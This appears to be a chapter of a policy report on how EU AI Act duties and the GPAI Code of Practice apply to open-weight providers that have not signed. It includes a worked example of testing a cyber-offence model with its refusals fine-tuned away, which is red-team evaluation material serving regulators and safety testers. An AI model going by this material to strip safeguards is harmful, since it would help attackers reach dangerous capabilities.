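An open-weight provider arguably gains less from signing than a closed one. Supervision based on adherence to the Code is most useful when a Measure is precise, like the deadlines for reporting incidents. The Measures that determine whether a provider may publish weights use terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust", so the AI Office needs much the same evidence to check adherence to them as it would to check compliance with the Act.

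A cooperative regulator also helps a provider more when the provider can fix its mistakes. If the Office finds a gap in a closed model's safeguards, the provider can add a filter and keep offering the model. A provider that has published the weights can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the Office's goodwill can't help it much with that model.

Signing also has drawbacks. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice in Place* (2025) that the Code's extensive requirements may conflict with a company's existing processes. CSET considers the Safety and Security chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. Open-weight providers take on a particular risk, because Measure 7.2 requires them to write down the conditions under which their justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs after the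 upload, the provider will have a documented problem that it may be unable to solve.

A provider would bear many of these costs even if it didn't sign. The duties in Article 55(1) apply to both signatories and non-signatories, and a provider outside the Code has to explain what it does instead. Companies had also adopted many of the practices before the Code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* looked for precedents for the draft Code's safety measures and found relevant statements from at least five companies for most of them. This is compatible with CSET's view, since each practice can be common in the industry even if no company follows all of them.

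The Code also provides a lighter regime for similarly safe or safer models and exempts a model from security duties if it is weaker than a downloadable one. Article 55(1) of the Act contains neither concession. A signatory can cite the Code for both, while any other provider would have to persuade the Office to accept the same reasoning.

Signatories can also use the Signatory Taskforce to influence how the Office interprets the Code, including Commitment 5, which still lacks official guidance. An open-weight provider on the Taskforce can press for a workable test of whether a safeguard is robust enough against fine-tuning. If only closed providers take part, the guidance may not suit open-weight providers.

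The value of lighter supervision depends on how closely the Office supervises everyone else. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Even so, staying out of the Code in the hope of avoiding attention seems risky for the provider of a very capable open-weight model. A small team has to choose its cases, and an irreversible release from a company that has not explained itself is an obvious choice. A signatory that publishes such a model should not count on avoiding scrutiny either, because its release is also irreversible.

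Signing therefore makes most sense for a provider whose model would pose an acceptable risk even without its safeguards. Thorough tests of a fine-tuned version already supply most of the information needed for the Model Report, and the provider gets a fairly predictable process in return for the extra paperwork. A provider gains much less if its case for acceptable risk depends on the model refusing harmful requests, because signatories must directly address whether those refusals would withstand a fine-tuning attack. A provider that doesn't sign avoids that commitment, but the AI Office could still ask the same question under Article 55(1).

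## What a provider that has not signed must show

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same four duties as a signatory, but it must work out its own way to prove that it meets them. Without a harmonised standard to follow, *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission expects the provider to list its measures and explain why they are adequate, and it decides through the AI Office whether the provider has shown enough.

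A provider that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55(1) of the AI Act, but not with the Code itself. The Act does not define "adequate" means of compliance. The nearest thing to a test is the European Commission's statement in its guidelines that measures against systemic risk should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate".

A non-signatory that releases an open-weight model would gain little by arguing that it only has to reduce systemic risk and that the acceptance determination comes only from the Code. Article 55(1) does require providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without using the word "acceptable". But a safeguard that downloaders can easily remove is hardly effective, and a provider that leaves a serious risk in place will struggle to show that its measures were proportionate to it.

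### The Commission's terms for non-signatories

One paragraph of the guidelines covers providers that do not adhere to the Code. The European Commission sets out these terms:

1. They must demonstrate compliance "via other adequate means" and report the measures they have implemented to the AI Office.
2. They should explain how those measures ensure compliance, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code.
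3. They may receive more requests for information, and more requests for access to the model for evaluations, throughout its lifecycle.

The Commission says the AI Office will make extra requests because it will understand less about how these providers comply. The Office will typically need more detail, including about modifications to the model over its lifecycle. An open-weight provider can expect questions about these modifications, since people it does not know make most of them.

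In a gap analysis, the provider goes through the Code Measure by Measure and records whether it does what the Measure says, does something else for the same purpose, or does nothing. It then justifies each difference. The words "for instance" make this format optional. But the Office's staff know the Code well, so a provider that chooses another format will probably have to answer the same questions later.

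The Commission's guidelines set out how it intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers file their reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform. The Commission says these reports cover how non-signatories "intend to comply", which suggests that a provider can file before it has finished complying. Neither the Act nor the guidelines sets a date for the report, and a provider does not have to wait for the Office's verdict before releasing a model. But a provider planning an open release would be wise to file well before the upload, while it can still act on objections.

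### How the AI Office's powers shape the file

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Act gives the Office three escalating powers. Each affects what a non-signatory should put in its file.

The first is the power to request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request includes its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the content. Optimistic claims in the company's documentation are therefore risky, because it may later have to repeat them in a formal answer.

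Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, either because the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The provider of a closed model has to grant access for this, but the AI Office can download an open-weight model. If the provider's documentation relies on the model refusing harmful requests, the Office can fine-tune a copy and test how much training it takes to remove the refusals. It would need the provider's help only for unpublished versions, source code or training records.

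Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments in a dialogue before any such request, and the Commission can make them binding and enforce them directly, even if the provider has not signed the code.

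Article 101 allows fines for breaching these duties, refusing to provide information or access, or ignoring a requested measure.

The Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

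The Office can also get information from other people. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain about its provider, and Mätzler reports that the Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knows that the safeguard tests went badly could report this.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several widely reported hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

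The Commission has not named the recipients. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models were among them. Five large developers, including Meta and Mistral, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

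Virkkunen described the questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, in particular against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. According to Euractiv, these were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

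An open-weight provider could answer the questions about theft and outside access fairly easily, but would struggle with the one about monitoring.

Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This is consistent with the Commission's warning that it will send more requests to companies it knows less about. But without the list of recipients, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether non-signatories received more requests than signatories.

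### A file for an invented provider

Suppose a company outside the EU has signed no part of the Code and plans to publish the weights of a new model. The model will use 100 billion parameters for each token and train on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion), three times the threshold.

The company must first notify the European Commission, within two weeks of settling on its computing budget and long before it has a model to test. If it doesn't, the Commission can fine it and still designate the model. The Commission says the threshold is under review, but the current figure still applies.

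The company also needs an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market, even if its licence is open source. Under Article 54, the representative:

- checks that the company has written its technical documentation and met its duties under Articles 53 and 55;
- keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the release;
- answers the AI Office's questions and cooperates with it;
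- ends the arrangement if it has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, and tells the Office why.

A careful representative will want to see the evidence before agreeing to act, which makes it the first outsider the company has to convince.

Some of that evidence is compulsory for signatories and non-signatories alike. Annex XI of the Act requires technical documentation for models with systemic risk to describe how the provider evaluated the model, what the results were, how it carried out adversarial testing, and how it adapted the model, for instance through fine-tuning. The company can build the rest of its file on this:

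| Duty under Article 55(1) | What the Code would have produced | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Test results in the Model Report, with random samples of inputs and outputs, and tests by independent evaluators | A test plan written in advance, complete results and logs, and a repeat of the main tests by an outside laboratory |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A Framework with risk tiers, and a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable | A safety case with a limit for each risk, an estimate for copies without safeguards, and a release decision signed by senior management |
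| Track and report serious incidents | A reporting process with first deadlines of 2 to 15 days | A written procedure with named staff, a contact address on the download page, regular searches of news and model repositories, and the Commission's own reporting form |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Security goals, and protection against theft until the weights are public | An independent audit and a test break-in, covering the weights before publication and any unreleased versions afterwards |

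The substitutes for incident reporting and cybersecurity are fairly easy to produce, because companies in other industries already use such procedures and audits. The European Commission says that the AI Office may take into account whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards. A certificate for a recognised information security standard would therefore help, though the provider would have to show that the certificate covers the model weights.

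The company has more freedom over testing. Article 55(1) does not mention independent evaluators, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The company could test everything in-house and record this as a gap. It would need a good reason, because the August requests show that the Office cares about outside evaluators whether or not a provider has signed.

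The company can also use a gap analysis to argue that a different method is better. Instead of following the Code's six-monthly updates, it might promise a new assessment within 30 days of someone publishing a much stronger fine-tuning attack or a dangerous altered copy of the model. For weights that never change, that schedule could catch problems sooner.

Some gaps would be hard to defend. For example, a company that left out loss of control, as the framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI does, would have to explain why Article 55(1) allows the omission, and running the missing tests would be simpler.

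### Proving that the risk is acceptable without refusals

The hardest part of the file is proving that the risk is acceptable even though attackers will use copies of the model that don't refuse harmful requests. The example below shows how to do this for cyber offence. All its numbers are invented.

The company sets its limit before testing. As in the earlier example, the limit is 0.05 additional severe attacks a year, the company expects 200 serious attempts a year, and it doubles its final estimate. This time it assumes that every attempt will use a stripped copy. The estimate before doubling must be no more than 0.025, so each attempt can have at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing a severe attack.

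The testers then build the most dangerous version of the model that a well-funded outsider could. They train it to stop refusing requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also train it further on hacking and on any material the company had filtered out of the training data, and give it the best tools available.

The provider can't show that it is within its limit simply by launching test attacks and counting the successes. If the true chance of success is p, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/8,000, this falls to 5% only after about 24,000 attacks, so the provider would need that many failed attacks, and no successful ones, to be 95% confident that it was within its limit.

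The provider can reduce the work by dividing an attack into stages that must all be completed. Suppose an attacker must break into a network, reach its control systems, and then do severe damage. If an attacker who reaches a stage has at most a 1 in 20 chance of completing it, the chance of completing all three is at most 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000.

The testers can now examine each stage separately. They start the second stage inside the network and the third at the control systems. All three results have to be right at once, so the company divides its 5% chance of error by three and allows 1.67% per stage. It needs 80 trials at each stage with no successes, because (19/20)^80 is just under 1.67%. The total is 240 trials instead of 24,000.

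Published weights stay in use for years, so the company also allows for better tools. If new tools raise the chance of completing each stage by a fifth, the chance of completing all three rises by 73% (1.2^3 = 1.73). To allow for this, the company has to show that the chance at each stage is at most 1 in 24 today. Showing this takes 97 failed trials at each stage, or 291 in total.

One success at any stage would undo the result. A company that thinks a success is likely at some stage should plan from the start to run 143 trials at that stage. Those trials would still support the figure of 1 in 24 if only one succeeded. Adding trials after a bad result would bias the test.

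A trial also has to be a full attempt, with as many retries as a real attacker could make. A test that stopped after one try would have made gpt-oss, for example, look much safer than it was.

This would be unusually strong evidence for a release decision, but it has weaknesses the company should admit in its file. The statistics account only for chance error. If the testers fine-tuned the model badly, all 291 trials would share the same mistake, so an outside team should build its own dangerous version and repeat part of the work. The figure of 200 attempts a year is a guess, and at 400 the estimate would be twice the limit. The Act contains no figure to support a limit of 0.05, so the company has to defend it, for instance by comparing it with risks that regulators accept elsewhere.

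The calculation is cautious in one way, because it attributes every success to the model. A non-signatory is somewhat freer than a signatory to argue from marginal risk, because the Code's rules on risk tiers don't bind it, but evidence for that argument would be just as scarce.

If the trial results don't support the company's case, improving the model's refusals won't help, because the calculation is already based on attackers removing them. The company would have to make the underlying model less capable of hacking or keep the weights private.

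### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. In its statement, which Mondaq reproduces, the company argued that Europe was on the wrong path on AI, and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". It cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission for a pause, and warned that overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it.

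Meta's complaint about scope has some basis, since the Code is much more detailed than Article 55(1), for example on outside evaluators. Its complaint about uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign, because signatories know which Measures the Office will check, while non-signatories have one paragraph of guidance and must find out what counts as adequate.

Meta's older open-weight models have until August 2027 to comply, but its new ones do not. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder, which Meta says matches ChatGPT and Claude. A model that good is probably in the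 upper tier, so Meta would need a file much like the invented company's if it published the weights.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories. None appears to have explained why publicly. They may object to the Code, consider their models to be below the threshold, or see little benefit in signing.

A provider that has not signed may still have to comply even if its model is below the threshold, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be an obvious candidate if it were not already covered, since it matched a leading closed model in government tests of hacking ability. The provider must comply as soon as it learns of the designation and must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. For an open-weight model, the weights would usually be public by then.

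### A licence that excludes the EU

A company could also try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. The law firm Paul, Weiss asked whether the guidelines create a safe harbour for developers that do business only outside the EU.

Under the guidelines, an exclusion counts only if it is clear and unequivocal and covers building the model into products intended for the EU market.

Two existing licences show what such a clause can look like. Meta's terms for Llama 4, from April 2025, deny rights to people living in the EU and companies based there. But they exempt end users of products that contain the model, so an American company could still sell Europeans a product built on it. This exclusion would probably fail the Commission's test. Tencent's 2025 licence for Hunyuan-A13B comes closer to passing, because it does not apply in the EU and forbids using the model there.

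Suppose the invented company copies Tencent's clause and uploads its weights to a global site. It could argue that it has not supplied the model for use on the EU market, since every European user breaks the licence. The Office could reply that the company knows Europeans can download the file in seconds. Under EU product rules, an online offer generally counts as supply on the EU market if the seller targets customers there, so the Office would probably look at what the company does as well as its licence.

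The company would have a fairly strong argument if it also blocked downloads from European addresses, had no European customers and objected when others offered the model there, but a weak one if it relied on the clause alone. If the company sold access to the same model in the EU through an API, the clause would achieve nothing, because the model would already be on the EU market.

If the exclusion were valid, a European company that built the model into a product would become the model's provider. Because it did not train the model, it might lack the records for even the simplest parts of the file, so most companies would choose another model.

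The exclusion would do little for safety, though, because someone outside Europe could use the model to attack a European hospital without breaking the clause. The Act would no longer apply to the company, but most of the risk to Europe would remain.

### Whether the Code binds companies that did not sign

Critics object that the Code is not really voluntary. The law firm William Fry argued that it could create a two-tier system, giving signatories a period of leniency while other providers faced immediate legal risk. That difference mattered little and has since ended.

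The gap analysis is a better argument for the objection. A provider that rejects the Code still has to compare its practices with the Code and explain every difference to the body that endorsed it. According to Mätzler, the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Office is treating the chapters as the standard and letting companies choose only how to meet it.

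As the Commission says, the Code formally creates no obligations. To fine a non-signatory, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, and the company could challenge the fine before the EU courts.

The Code's influence on providers that have not signed depends on how specific each Measure is. These providers have real freedom over precise rules such as reporting deadlines, six-monthly updates and document formats. They have little freedom over how robust safeguards must be, because the Code's standard for signatories already follows closely from the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The decision to publish weights depends mostly on whether safeguards are robust enough, so an open-weight provider that would most want freedom on this point gains little by not signing.

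### Enforcing the duties outside Europe

The AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan reported when the powers took effect. It is less certain whether the Office can make a foreign company obey, since that depends on what the company has to lose in Europe.

Meta has offices, advertising customers and hundreds of millions of users in the EU, so it can hardly ignore a fine. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in Europe. A smaller developer that publishes its weights for free and has no European staff or assets could refuse to answer, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. It might also not appoint a representative, leaving the AI Office with nobody in the EU to contact.

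In an earlier data protection case, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data. The company had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights.

The Office has some indirect means of pressure. European businesses may avoid a model whose provider is in open conflict with the Office, and cloud companies and hosting sites with European customers would probably cooperate if the Office asked them to stop offering the model. The provider would lose paying customers and prestige as a result. The Office can also evaluate the published weights without the provider's help and warn potential victims about what it finds.

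The Office's best chance to act against a developer that won't cooperate is still before publication, but it may not know a release is coming if the developer hasn't notified it. The duties are therefore harder to enforce against a developer that only gives its model away than against a company that sells to Europeans.
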